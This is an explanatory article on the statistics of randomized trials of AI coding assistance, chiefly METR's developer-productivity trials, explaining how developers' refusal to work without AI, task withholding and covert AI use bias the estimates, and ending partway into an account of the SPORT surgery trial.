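# Randomized trials of AI assistance when participants refuse to work without AI

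## What does a randomized trial of AI assistance measure, and what must participants accept?

In a randomized trial of AI assistance, researchers choose at random who works with AI, or which tasks a person does with it, and compare the results. They measure uplift, the change in a person's productivity caused by having AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs these trials on software developers because it wants to know how much AI is speeding up AI research, which could in turn make AI progress even faster.

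A randomized trial of AI assistance needs participants who will do some of their work without AI. That work is the control condition, which researchers compare with the AI-assisted work. In early 2025, METR found 16 experienced developers who agreed to this. When it recruited again that August, enough developers objected to working without AI that METR (2026) called the new data an unreliable signal.

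### Why not just compare users with non-users?

Comparing AI users with non-users is easy and common, but it can mislead because people choose whether to use AI, and those who choose it were often different to begin with. Stray (2025) compared 25 users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with 14 non-users at NAV IT, a large public-sector organization, using two years of their code contributions. The users were more active, but they had been more active before Copilot arrived, and their activity did not change significantly after they adopted it. Anyone who looked only at the later period would have credited Copilot with a gap that predated it. Pay data have the same problem. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025), which links a survey of 18,000 Danish workers to official registers, reports that ChatGPT's users already earned slightly more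 before it existed, even given their shorter tenure.

Following the same person over time removes fixed differences between people, but not differences between weeks. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, tracked 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests (proposed code changes) in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks when they did not use it, at similar hours of coding and browsing. But an engineer in a productive stretch might both use Copilot more and finish more work, and comparing weeks with similar hours only partly accounts for this. The result held in seven tests that Heilman and colleagues ran against rival explanations. They acknowledge that interpreting it as causal still requires assuming that no unmeasured feature of a week drives both Copilot use and output, which nobody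 can test directly.

### Two times for one task

A task such as fixing a bug has what statisticians call two potential outcomes: the time a developer would need with AI and the time the same developer would need without it. The effect of AI on the task is the difference between them. Researchers can't observe both, because the developer can fix the bug only once, so they estimate an average effect over many tasks instead.

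Letting developers choose which tasks to do with AI distorts that average, and assigning the tasks by coin flip prevents this. As a made-up example, suppose a developer has four tasks, and AI would cut the time for each by a fifth.

| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 24 |
| B | 60 | 48 |
| C | 120 | 96 |
| D | 150 | 120 |
| Average | 90 | 72 |

When developers choose for themselves, the developer uses AI for the long tasks, C and D, and does A and B by hand. An observer sees an average of 108 minutes with AI and 45 without, and wrongly concludes that AI more than doubles the time. If a coin flip decides instead, the split can still be lopsided with only four tasks, but long tasks are equally likely to be done with or without AI. Over many such tasks, the averages settle near 72 minutes with AI and 90 without, which is the true 20% saving. Randomization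 also balances, on average, the factors nobody thought to measure, such as the developer's mood, the state of the code, and how badly someone described the bug. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, therefore says that randomization identifies an average effect, where "identifies" means that the effect can be determined from the data, given stated assumptions.

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is designed to estimate, including for which people and which tasks. Two trials of "AI and productivity" can have quite different estimands. METR (2026), in a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, distinguishes speed uplift from value uplift. Speed uplift is how much faster a person finishes a given set of tasks with AI. Value uplift is how much more valuable a person's total output is with AI, counting changes in which tasks they choose. METR's trials of developers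 measure speed uplift.

Participants do not always follow their random assignment. The standard response is to estimate the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in outcomes between the groups as assigned, whatever participants then did. A task assigned to be done without AI stays in that group even if the developer used AI on it. Moving it to the other group would make the comparison depend partly on the developer's choices, and *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) warns that those choices may be related to the outcome, which would invalidate the comparison. The intention-to-treat estimate therefore measures the effect of being told to use or avoid AI, which may differ from the effect of using it.

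Participants can depart from the plan at several points:

- Noncompliance is using AI on work assigned to go without it, or not using it on work assigned to have it.
- Attrition is the loss of participants or tasks after assignment, so that their outcomes are missing.
- Task selection is participants' choice, before assignment, of which tasks to submit to the trial.

If participants choose which tasks to submit, assignment is still random, but the trial estimates the effect of AI only on tasks they were willing to submit. Attrition is a more serious problem because it can make the two groups less comparable after randomization.

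### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks, run from February to June 2025. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour rather than a fixed amount per task, because paying per task would have encouraged them to split work into small pieces or lower their standards.

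Each developer listed real work they wanted to do on their own project, such as fixing bugs and adding features, ideally split into tasks of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. It randomized 25 early tasks slightly differently, but excluding them barely changes the result. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was disallowed, they could use search engines but not generative tools. Developers did the tasks in any order, recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took, including any fixes after another developer reviewed the code. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed.

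METR fixed the list of tasks before randomly assigning AI, so AI could not inflate the outcome. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or pull requests, which can increase without any more work getting done. METR also assigned AI by task rather than by developer, so everyone worked under both conditions. With only 16 developers, METR would have learned very little from giving AI to eight and denying it to the other eight, because one unusually fast developer could have skewed the result.

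The estimand was the percentage change in expected completion time when METR allowed AI, compared with when it did not. Allowed, not used: this is an intention-to-treat effect. To estimate it, Becker and colleagues fitted the regression

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the coin allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained. The intercept α sets the baseline, δ captures how strongly the forecasts predict actual times, and β is the effect of allowing AI. Logarithms turn proportional changes into sums, so a ten-minute fix and a four-hour job can share one equation.

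The forecast serves as a measure of difficulty, and the assignment cannot have influenced it because developers gave it before the coin flip. By chance, the AI-allowed tasks were somewhat harder, with an average no-AI forecast of 116 minutes, compared with 106 for the others. AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer in the raw averages and 19% longer after adjusting for difficulty.

That 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.174. The percentage change in task time is e^β − 1, and e^0.174 is about 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer. The standard error is roughly 0.079, which gives a confidence interval for β of about 0.02 to 0.33. Converted the same way, these become the +2% and +39% that METR reports. For small coefficients, the percentage is close to the coefficient itself, but the difference grows with the coefficient. The top Copilot coefficient in the Microsoft study is 0.340, which Heilman and colleagues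 convert to 40.5%.

These developers were slower with AI allowed, but they did not notice. Their forecasts beforehand implied that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. METR (2026), introducing a later survey of technical workers, describes the developers' error as an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

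The evidence for the perception gap is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The interval for the slowdown starts at +2%, so it only just excludes no effect, but all of it is far from what the developers believed. METR considered focusing its announcement on the gap for that reason, and because it expected the gap to hold in more settings than the slowdown. It led with the slowdown anyway because it thought a real, measured effect should be stated plainly.

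The slowdown shrank steadily as developers expected more help from AI, and they were not slowed down on the third of tasks where they expected the most. These are small subgroups, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them. The pattern still matters because developers decide whether to accept work without AI based on how much they believe it helps. If they misjudge the amount but rank tasks roughly correctly, the tasks they most want to keep AI for may well be the ones where it helps most.

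The 19% result describes the AI of early 2025, not current tools, as used by experts on large, mature codebases they knew very well. In a progress report that year, METR (2025) called it a snapshot of capabilities in a specific setting. By February 2026, METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than its early-2025 estimates implied.

### What the developers had to accept

METR needed developers to agree to two things, and that agreement became hard to keep getting. Developers had to let random assignment decide whether they could use AI on each task they submitted, which meant doing about half of the tasks without it. They also had to finish every task they submitted, with or without AI.

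Heilman and colleagues ruled out a randomized trial at Microsoft, where Copilot was already everywhere, because taking it away from a random group would have disrupted their work and pushed them toward some other assistant. They also objected that such a trial would measure the harm of losing a tool instead of the benefit of having one. The two may differ because a developer who has built a working day around AI may be slower without it than one who never had it.

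In early 2025, developers mostly finished the tasks they were assigned, with or without AI. They completed 246 tasks, while three developers left a total of 7 AI-disallowed tasks unfinished and four left 6 AI-allowed ones. Among developers who left nothing unfinished, the slowdown was 21%, close to the main result. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because the task had proved too hard (11 cases), was no longer relevant (5) or had been done by someone else (3). Becker and colleagues asked the developers about the dropped tasks, reviewed the tasks, and found no link between dropping a task and whether AI was allowed. Such a link could have biased the result, for example if developers had dropped tasks they disliked doing without AI.

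METR used screen recordings to check whether developers followed the rules. Developers used AI in 3 of the 54 labeled recordings of AI-disallowed tasks, at least once apparently by accident. They used no AI in 16.4% of the 44 usable recordings of AI-allowed tasks. This broke no rule, since AI was optional on those tasks, but it moves the intention-to-treat effect slightly toward zero.

The compliance check covers long tasks least well, where the temptation to use AI was presumably strongest, because METR had people label the shorter recordings first. The good compliance figures also describe only the developers who remained after METR removed one for widespread cheating on a first batch of tasks and left that work out of all the results.

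Becker and colleagues recognized that developers who rely heavily on AI might be less willing to sign up for the trial, though nobody raised this during recruitment. After the trial, one participant said they would probably not take part in another because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

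## What happened when developers would not give up AI, and how did it bias the result?

METR started a second trial in August 2025, two months after the first one ended, to see how the effect of AI was changing. It kept the same design, randomly deciding for each task whether developers could use AI. But by then many developers used agentic tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task from a written instruction, and more of them objected to working without AI.

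### The late-2025 trial

METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The 57 developers had a median of 10 years' experience. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. It paid everyone $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
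|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means developers finished faster when METR allowed AI. Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither estimate rules out that AI made no difference. The returning developers appear to have gained more than the new ones, but the intervals are so wide that the difference could easily be due to chance.

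The swing from +19% to −18% is also hard to interpret. Only 10 of the original 16 developers came back, and those 10 had agreed a second time to do about half their tasks without AI. The swing therefore reflects changes in both the tools and who took part. METR bases its view that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 on conversations with participants, and treats the trial's data as very weak evidence for the size of the change.

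METR distrusts the estimates mainly because developers kept themselves, or some of their tasks, out of the trial. It also found several problems it judged less severe. Some developers said the quality of their work differed between conditions, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. If they wrote more with AI, the extra work would have lengthened the AI-allowed times and hidden part of AI's benefit. Some left tasks unfinished when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and some struggled to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

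### The developers and tasks that stayed out

A larger share of developers than before told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. METR gives no count of those who refused to enrol, and a complete count would be hard to get. The recruitment notice for the first trial, which Becker and colleagues reproduce, warned that the trial might restrict developers to working without language models, so anyone who disliked the idea could choose not to apply. Fifty-one developers filled in the initial survey for that trial, but nobody knows how many others read the notice and did not apply.

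The developers who did enrol could still avoid doing some tasks without AI, because they chose which tasks to submit. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for this reason. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. A developer in that group might have withheld one task in twenty or most of them. METR says only that the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and a minority of tasks.

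Some of this had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, Ruby, who works on the code of the LessWrong forum, recalls keeping back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Ruby also left out large, open-ended new work because it was hard to describe as a neat task, though AI might have helped more there. This second omission came from the request for small, well-defined tasks, so it would remain even if every developer accepted the no-AI condition.

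Lower pay could also explain the refusals. If the draw disallows AI on a task that would take an hour with it, a developer who believes AI halves the time a task takes expects to work an extra hour. METR pays for that hour, and the developer may accept this at $150 but not at $50. Better AI and lower pay therefore both make refusal more likely. Both changed between the two trials, and nobody in the second trial got the old rate, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

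From its interviews and surveys, METR concludes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut probably contributed. The cause matters for the bias because a developer who declines to join because $50 is too little for any work may benefit from AI no more than those who joined, in which case losing that developer shrinks the sample without lowering the estimate. METR is considering higher pay for future trials, which would help most if money was a large part of the problem.

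### How missing tasks change the answer

If developers withhold a task before it is randomized, the comparison between AI and no-AI tasks stays fair, but the trial estimates the effect of AI only on tasks that developers were willing to risk doing without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would all take equally long without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, so the average saving over all ten is (6 × 10% + 4 × 60%) / 10, or 30%. The developer dreads doing those four without AI and withholds some or all of them from the trial.

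| Tasks the developer submits | Calculation | Saving the trial finds |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | (6 × 10% + 4 × 60%) / 10 | 30% |
| Eight, withholding two of the four | (6 × 10% + 2 × 60%) / 8 | 22.5% |
| Six, withholding all four | (6 × 10%) / 6 | 10% |

Each of these figures is correct for the tasks behind it. The mistake comes from taking the 10% as the effect of AI on this developer's work. Collecting more data doesn't help, because a trial with thousands of tasks selected in the same way would only give a narrower interval around 10%. (METR's regression averages logarithms, which would turn the 30% and 22.5% into about 35% and 27% and leave the 10% as it is.)

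The size of the error depends on how much is missing and how different it is. Let w be the share of tasks that developers withhold, s the average saving on submitted tasks, and h the average saving on withheld tasks. For equally long tasks,

true saving = s + w(h − s)

When the developer withholds all four tasks, the result is 10% + 0.4 × (60% − 10%), which is 30% again. The trial measures only s.

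The bias can be much larger when tasks differ in length. Suppose a developer submits ten one-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and withholds one like the task METR's participant described, which takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The trial would measure a saving of 10%. Across all eleven tasks, AI would cut the total from 30 hours to 11, a saving of 63%.

Likewise, if the developers who gain most from AI refuse to enrol, the trial measures the average effect only for the others. The two kinds of selection can add up, since a developer who enrols reluctantly may then withhold the tasks where AI helps most.

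### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR argues that the true benefit to these developers is probably at least as large as its estimate, because the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most. In the formula, this means h is greater than s. The argument holds if developers withhold the tasks where AI actually saves the most time, but they can only choose those tasks based on how much time they expect AI to save.

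Suppose AI saves 10% on six tasks and nothing on the other four, but the developer is convinced that it helps most on those four and withholds them from the trial. The trial's estimate is 10%, which is too high because the true saving over all ten tasks is 6%. If developers' expectations were unrelated to the real savings, the withheld tasks would be like the submitted ones on average, and the estimate would not be biased.

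The lower-bound argument needs developers to know which tasks AI helps with more, and it can hold even if they misjudge how much AI helps. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But someone who overestimates every saving by 40 percentage points still ranks the tasks correctly, and so withholds the ones AI helps with most.

In the first trial, AI slowed developers less on tasks where they expected more help from it, which is some evidence that they can do this. Becker and colleagues also had developers rate their familiarity with each kind of task before it was randomly assigned. AI slowed them more on familiar tasks, which fits their reports that it helped most with unfamiliar work. One developer, new to a feature of the version-control system Git, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

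These patterns could be partly chance, and they come only from tasks that developers submitted. Developers presumably withheld the tasks for which they had the most extreme expectations. Nobody has checked whether those expectations are accurate, and a developer who thinks a task would take 20 hours by hand may never have tried doing it that way.

Developers may also withhold tasks for reasons other than speed. Becker and colleagues report that 69% of the developers in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards, although AI had slowed the group down, and some said that working with AI took less effort. Someone who compares working by hand to a long walk may mean that it is tedious as well as slow. If developers withhold the tasks they find most tedious, the estimate is a lower bound only if AI also saves the most time on those tasks. That seems plausible for repetitive work, but METR has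 not tested it.

The evidence is weaker still for the developers who refuse to enrol. METR's argument assumes that the keenest users of AI gain the most from it. In the first trial, one developer reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and their tasks went about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and Becker and colleagues found an effect of roughly zero for the two combined. Two people can't settle whether heavy users gain more, but the correction removes what little support the trial gave that idea.

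Even if selection pulls the estimate down, 18% is not a minimum for the returning developers, because the estimate is also subject to chance. The interval for this group runs from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown, so the true saving on the submitted tasks could well be smaller than 18%.

### A reanalysis by predicted saving

METR released its late-2025 data, so others can check whether AI again helped more where developers expected it to. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% speedup over the whole sample. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

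The direction of the difference supports METR's argument, but the evidence is suggestive at best. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because it gave a larger difference, and reports no confidence intervals. Tasks with a predicted saving of an hour or more are also mostly long, so the difference may be partly due to task length.

TFD also estimated an effect for each developer, and the largest speedup was 25%. Such individual estimates are very uncertain. For example, Ruby reports that METR's interval for Ruby alone in the first trial ran from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup.

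To estimate how much of the speedup selection might hide, TFD assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing. It assigned the missing tasks the average speedup plus the seven-point gap between the two kinds of task, and the missing developers the 25% speedup of the developer whom AI had helped most. Averaging these with the observed effects gave a speedup of 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favor a large speedup, and does not present 20% as a best guess. Its assumption that half of all tasks were missing goes well beyond METR's report that up to half of the developers had withheld some tasks.

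The answer depends heavily on these assumptions. If the measured saving is 6%, and developers withheld a tenth of their work, on which AI would have saved 30%, the formula above gives a true saving of about 8%. If they withheld a fifth, on which AI would have saved 60%, the true saving is about 17%. It is impossible to tell from METR's data which case is right, because the data does not include the withheld tasks.

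### Randomization bias

Economists had run into this problem decades earlier. James Heckman, an economist at the University of Chicago, calls it randomization bias, which occurs when random assignment changes who takes part in an experiment and therefore what it measures. Heckman (2020), *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited*, updates an argument he first published in 1992. He points out that statisticians developed randomized experiments for agriculture, and that people, unlike plots of land, can anticipate a treatment and opt out of it.

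Heckman separates two groups that a simple account of a trial treats as one. The first consists of people who would take part in a program if there were no experiment. The second consists of people who take part once they know that a lottery may exclude them. An experiment on the second group gives the right average effect for the first if any one of these conditions holds:

- Randomization does not change who takes part.
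- The effect is the same for everyone.
- Effects differ, but people's decisions to take part do not depend on how much they themselves would gain.

METR's estimate comes from the tasks developers submitted, which may differ from the work they would normally do with AI available. Developers said they withheld tasks because the random draw could require them to work without AI. This would not bias the estimate if AI helped equally on every task, but that is hard to believe for software work, where AI may write a routine test in seconds and do badly in a large old codebase. The estimate would also be unbiased if the choice of tasks were unrelated to AI's real gains. That could be true even though developers chose tasks by expected gain, provided that their expectations were unrelated to the real gains. The case that METR's estimate is biased at all therefore depends on developers having some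 idea of where AI helps them.

Heckman draws his main evidence from a trial of job training in the United States in the late 1980s. MDRC, which ran the trial, asked local training centers to let it turn away a random share of applicants, and more than 90% of the centers refused. Of 228 centers that MDRC contacted, 62% raised ethical or public relations concerns about random assignment, and 48% feared missing their recruitment targets. MDRC raised the centers' compensation sevenfold. For some centers, it also cut an applicant's chance of being turned away from one in two to as low as one in six.

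METR could make a similar offer and disallow AI on one task in six instead of one in two. Developers might then withhold fewer tasks, because they would be less likely to have to do each one without AI. But the result would be less precise for the same number of tasks, because there would be few no-AI tasks to compare with. If task times vary equally in both conditions, a trial with a one-in-six split needs 1.8 times as many tasks to be as precise as one with an even split, so METR would need about 1,440 tasks instead of 800.

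The job-training case shows how common refusal can be, but not how it affected the estimate. Heckman cites two medical studies that offer more direct evidence. In a study of drugs for children, 4% of parents refused to take part when treatment was not randomized. When researchers asked some of the same parents to join a randomized version, 34% refused, though the treatments were no more threatening. In a trial of a treatment for cirrhosis, a liver disease, patients assigned to go without the new treatment died at a substantially lower rate than patients who had refused to join the trial, even though both groups got the same alternative care. The refusers evidently differed in a way that mattered for the outcome, so a trial without them could not represent them.

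Heckman also argues that people's decisions about whether to participate show how much they think they gain. In METR's case, the refusals are good evidence that developers had come to value AI highly, but much weaker evidence of how much time it saved, because developers had badly misjudged that in the first trial.

### Listing every task before the trial

METR has considered a fixed-task experiment, in which it would assign developers their tasks, with or without AI. Developers could not withhold tasks, but the trial would lose the real, self-chosen work that made METR's design unusual. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. METR expects this to reduce the bias from which tasks developers submit but increase the bias from which developers take part, since few heavy users would risk losing AI completely. This design would also be less precise.

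A smaller change would keep the design and ask developers to list all the work they expect to do during the trial. They would mark the tasks they are not willing to submit and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI, as they already do for submitted tasks. Only the submitted tasks would be randomized, so nobody would have to give up AI on any additional tasks.

The list has to exist before the trial starts because researchers could not reliably reconstruct it later. Projects keep public lists of bugs and planned features, but Becker and colleagues note that about half of the tasks in the first trial had never been formally recorded there.

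With such a list, METR would know w, the share of work that is missing, which it now has to guess. It could then calculate limits on how much time AI saves across all the work. Suppose developers withhold a fifth of their tasks, all tasks are equally long, and the trial finds that AI saves 10% of the time on the rest. If the withheld tasks would take somewhere between 20% more time and 90% less with AI, the saving across all the work lies between 4% and 26%. The range is wide but does not depend on whether developers know where AI helps.

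METR could narrow the range by assuming that AI affects withheld tasks as it affects submitted tasks with similar forecasts. TFD estimates a speedup of 12% for tasks with a predicted saving of an hour or more and 5% for the others. If the first group made up 20% of the submitted tasks but 40% of the full list, for example, correcting the mix would raise the average speedup from 6.4% to 7.8%. This method fails for tasks so dependent on AI that no developer submits anything like them, because there are no comparable results to use.

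Developers would presumably do the withheld tasks anyway, with AI, and could record how long they took. Only the time without AI would then be missing, and the developers' forecasts give some idea of it. In the first trial, the correlation between forecast and actual time on AI-disallowed tasks was 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. METR could check how far off the no-AI forecasts were on submitted tasks and adjust the others accordingly. This assumes that developers judge the tasks they dread as accurately as the rest, but they might well exaggerate how long the dreaded tasks would take by hand.

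The economist Barbara Sianesi has done comparable work on Employment Retention and Advancement, a British employment program. More than a quarter of the eligible people were missing from its randomized trial, some because they refused random assignment and others because they were never offered it (Sianesi 2012, *Dealing with randomisation bias in a social experiment*). *Evidence of randomisation bias in a large-scale social experiment* (Sianesi 2017) estimates how randomization changed participation and proposes a way to judge how well the trial's results represent the people it would have included without random assignment. The method is not experimental, so it needs assumptions that the trial did not.

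A task list collected only from participants leaves out developers who never enrol. To include them, METR would need to ask everyone who declines to enrol to complete the same list and forecasts, without taking part in the random assignment. Some would probably agree, since it would take about an hour and they could keep using AI.

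## What can be recovered when participants break their assignment or drop out?

When a developer secretly uses AI on a task assigned to be done without it, METR gets a completion time for working with AI instead of without it, and when a developer abandons a task, METR gets no completion time. Statisticians have methods for both problems, but these rest on assumptions that the trial mostly can't check, and the most useful methods cover only some of the tasks.

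### How often control groups use AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found covert AI use in pilots for a trial of how AI affects the learning of programming skills. Participants completed coding tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used, and then took a quiz on it. Half had an AI assistant for the coding tasks, and no one was allowed to use AI on the quiz. In the first pilot, with 39 crowd workers, 35% of those assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, with 107, the researchers gave a stricter warning, but about 25% still used it. The researchers detected this from logs of participants copying the instructions or pasting code into the editor, so they could have missed someone who read an answer on a phone and retyped it.

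The researchers then moved to a second crowdworking platform, where they could record screens, and found no AI use in the control group. The platform and the recording changed together, so it is unclear which of them stopped the AI use. Pay may also matter. Participants in the main trial received a flat $150, which rewards finishing quickly, whereas METR paid by the hour and saw little forbidden AI use in its first trial.

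Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, most often on biological risks. One of them expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, where a control group usually has no way to get the drug. The interviewees suggested several precautions:

- monitor the control group's AI use and remove people who break the rules;
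- hold an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty;
- hand out locked-down laptops or block AI websites on the network;
- keep the two groups apart, for example by scheduling them at different times.

Several also wanted incentives that reward compliance, because monitoring alone may not be enough. But Paskov and colleagues note that paying for good performance, which makes a study more realistic, also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

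Locked-down laptops work better for an hour-long exercise than for METR's trials, in which developers work on their own projects with their own tools. Screen recording is easier to combine with ordinary work. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a trial in which university students had to record their screens. Recording can still miss a second device, and some developers may not agree to it.

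### Comparing tasks by what developers actually did

An "as-treated" analysis ignores the assignment and compares tasks done with AI to tasks done without it. This brings back the selection that randomization removed. A "per-protocol" analysis, which drops every task on which the participant broke the assignment, has the same effect, as does removing rule-breakers, which some of the interviewees suggested.

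*Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* (Herbert, Kasza and Bø, 2018) illustrates this with an imaginary trial of exercise for knee pain. Depressed patients are less likely to do the exercises and tend to report more pain. Both analyses leave fewer depressed patients in the exercise group than in the comparison group, so exercise looks more effective than it is.

The error can also go the other way. In a trial that randomizes tasks, there are three kinds of task to consider:

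- On a complier task, the developer uses AI if allowed and works by hand if not.
- On an always-taker task, the developer uses AI whatever the assignment.
- On a never-taker task, the developer works by hand whatever the assignment.

One developer can have all three. They might fix a typo by hand even when AI is allowed, follow the rules on an ordinary bug, and use AI on a daunting task even when it is forbidden. Here is a made-up trial with 100 tasks in each group:

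| Kind of task | Tasks in each group | Average minutes, AI allowed | Average minutes, AI disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | 40 | 110 (with AI) | 110 (with AI) |
| Complier | 55 | 80 (with AI) | 100 (by hand) |
| Never-taker | 5 | 20 (by hand) | 20 (by hand) |
| All tasks | 100 | 89 | 100 |

In the table, AI saves 20% on every complier task, and nothing suggests that it slows anyone down. The intention-to-treat effect is a saving of 11 minutes, or 11%. An as-treated analysis compares the 135 tasks done with AI, which average about 98 minutes, with the 65 done by hand, which average about 88. AI appears to make developers 11% slower in this analysis because all the daunting tasks were done with AI. A per-protocol analysis compares the 95 AI-allowed tasks done with AI, which average 92.6 minutes, with the 60 AI-disallowed tasks done by hand, which average 93.3, so AI appears to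 save less than 1%.

### The effect on compliers

Researchers can recover that 20% without knowing which tasks are which. Let a, c and n be the shares of always-taker, complier and never-taker tasks. Let A and N be the average times for always-takers and never-takers, and let C₁ and C₀ be the average times for compliers with and without AI. The averages for the two groups are:

AI allowed: a·A + n·N + c·C₁

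AI disallowed: a·A + n·N + c·C₀

The first two terms are the same in both lines, because the assignment doesn't change what happens on those tasks. Subtracting leaves c·(C₁ − C₀), so the intention-to-treat effect is the effect on compliers multiplied by their share of the tasks.

That share comes from how often developers used AI in each group. When AI is disallowed, only always-takers use it, here on 40% of tasks. When AI is allowed, always-takers and compliers both use it, on 95% of tasks. The difference, 55%, is the share of compliers. Therefore

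effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect / (share using AI when allowed − share using AI when disallowed)

In the example, 11 minutes divided by 0.55 is 20 minutes. Compliers take 100 minutes by hand, the same as the average for the whole AI-disallowed group, so the saving is also 20%. (If the two averages differed, researchers would have to work out the compliers' own average before converting minutes to a percentage, which the same data allow.)

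This is an instrumental-variable estimate. The instrument is the random assignment, which changes AI use but is unrelated to how hard the task is. Economists call the result a local average treatment effect, a term associated with Imbens and Angrist (1994). EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* gives a similar example, in which 90% of one group and 10% of the other take the treatment. Dividing an intention-to-treat effect of 40 by the difference in uptake, 0.8, gives a local average treatment effect of 50.

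The ratio equals the effect on compliers only under three assumptions.

The two groups must contain the same mix of tasks, apart from chance differences. Random assignment ensures this, provided that participants don't then drop out.

The formula assumes that being allowed AI affects the time for a task only by changing whether the developer uses it. Covert use makes this doubtful, because a developer who is hiding it may paste a few questions into a chatbot, but run a full coding agent when AI is allowed. Suppose that open use would cut the always-taker tasks in the example from 110 minutes to 100. The intention-to-treat effect would then rise to 15 minutes. The formula attributes the extra time saved to compliers, so the ratio would rise to about 27 minutes, although the effect on compliers would still be 20.

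There must be no "defiers", participants who use AI only when told not to. This is the easiest of the three assumptions to accept for AI trials, since it is hard to see why a developer would behave that way.

Researchers also need an accurate count of AI use. If developers in the example hid some of it and METR saw AI on only 25% of the disallowed tasks, the calculation would be 11 / 0.70, and the estimate would fall to about 16 minutes. An amnesty is better used to get an honest count than to decide whose data to throw away, because with that count researchers can keep every task and correct for the rule-breaking.

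The correction for METR's first trial is small and can be calculated roughly. In the usable recordings, developers used AI on about 84% of tasks where it was allowed and about 6% of tasks where it was disallowed, a difference of 78 percentage points. Dividing METR's coefficient of 0.174, which is on a logarithmic scale, by 0.78 gives 0.223, which raises the estimated slowdown from 19% to 25%. This calculation treats the labeled recordings as typical, though they skew towards shorter tasks.

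Dividing by the share of compliers also increases the standard error, by a factor of about 1.8 with 55% compliers, even if the share is known exactly. A trial would need about 3.3 times as many tasks to estimate the effect on compliers as precisely as it would with full compliance.

### Who the estimate leaves out

The 20% estimate applies to 55 of every 100 tasks. The trial doesn't measure how long the 40 always-taker tasks would take without AI. They might take 200 minutes, in which case AI saves 45% on them, but the estimate would still be 20%. These may be the tasks of most interest, because developers break the rules where they most want AI. As reliance on AI grows, more tasks move into this group, and the estimate covers a smaller and less typical part of the work.

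Researchers can say something about the missing tasks if they are willing to assume more. In *Going beyond LATE*, Chen, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2016) derive limits on the average effect for a whole population, using data from Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people. They assume, among other things, that the treatment does not, on average, harm particular groups, including people whose behavior the assignment doesn't change. If AI likewise doesn't slow developers down on average on always-taker or never-taker tasks, then using AI on every task instead of none would save at least 11 minutes per task in the example, because the complier tasks alone contribute that much. But METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down, so this assumption may not hold.

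### A trial in which almost half the patients switched

The Spine Patient Outcomes Research Trial (SPORT), medicine's best-known case of mass noncompliance, compared surgery with nonsurgical care for a herniated disk in the lower back. *Surgical vs Nonoperative Treatment for Lumbar Disk Herniation* (Weinstein, Tosteson and colleagues, 2006) reports results for 501 patients randomized at 13 clinics. Within three months, only 50% of those assigned to surgery had undergone it, while 30% of those assigned to nonsurgical care had also had surgery. In the end, 140 of 232 patients in the surgery group (60%) and 107 of 240 in the nonsurgical group (45%) had an operation.

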